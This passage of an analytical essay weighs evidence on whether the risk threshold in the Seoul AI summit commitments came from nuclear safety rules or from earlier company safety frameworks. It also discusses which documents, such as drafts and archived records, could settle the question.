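| Dates | The drafters could have read the nuclear rule before they wrote the threshold | They could have, but Anthropic and OpenAI had also published thresholds in 2023 |
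| Drafts | An early version mentions nuclear plants or copies a numerical limit | The final text does neither |
| Named authors | A drafter had worked on nuclear safety, or says that the idea came from it | The text names the companies that signed, not the people who wrote it |
| Citations | Papers prepared for the summit cite a nuclear rule | Researchers have cited such rules, but that does not show what the drafters read |

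The last row is easy to misread. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* cites the safety goals that the American nuclear regulator published in 1983, but the paper appeared in April 2025, eleven months after the summit, so it shows that critics later made the connection. Hatz lists scholars who recommend nuclear-style risk limits for AI, but a recommendation is evidence about the drafters only if they saw it before they finished the text.

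Drafts would be the most valuable documents. If an early version mentioned nuclear plants and a later one did not, that would show that governments or companies had removed the reference but kept the idea. If the first version came from a company and used the wording of its own safety framework, the nuclear explanation would lose most of its support. Britain normally transfers official records to its National Archives after about 20 years, so the Seoul papers would be due in about 2044. Freedom of information requests could produce some of them sooner, though officials may withhold documents whose release would harm relations with other countries.

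On present evidence, the company frameworks are the most likely immediate source, because they came only months earlier and some of the same companies signed the Seoul commitments. The word "intolerable" is only weak evidence for a nuclear origin, because the commitments leave out the most distinctive parts of the British system. The drafters may also not have needed a particular source, since such limits are common, including speed limits and blood alcohol limits for drivers.

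Proving where the threshold came from would not show why governments and companies accepted it. An official could have copied a nuclear rule without telling anyone, and the others could have agreed because the result was voluntary. To show that the comparison persuaded them, a historian would need minutes or letters in which people defended the threshold by pointing to nuclear plants.
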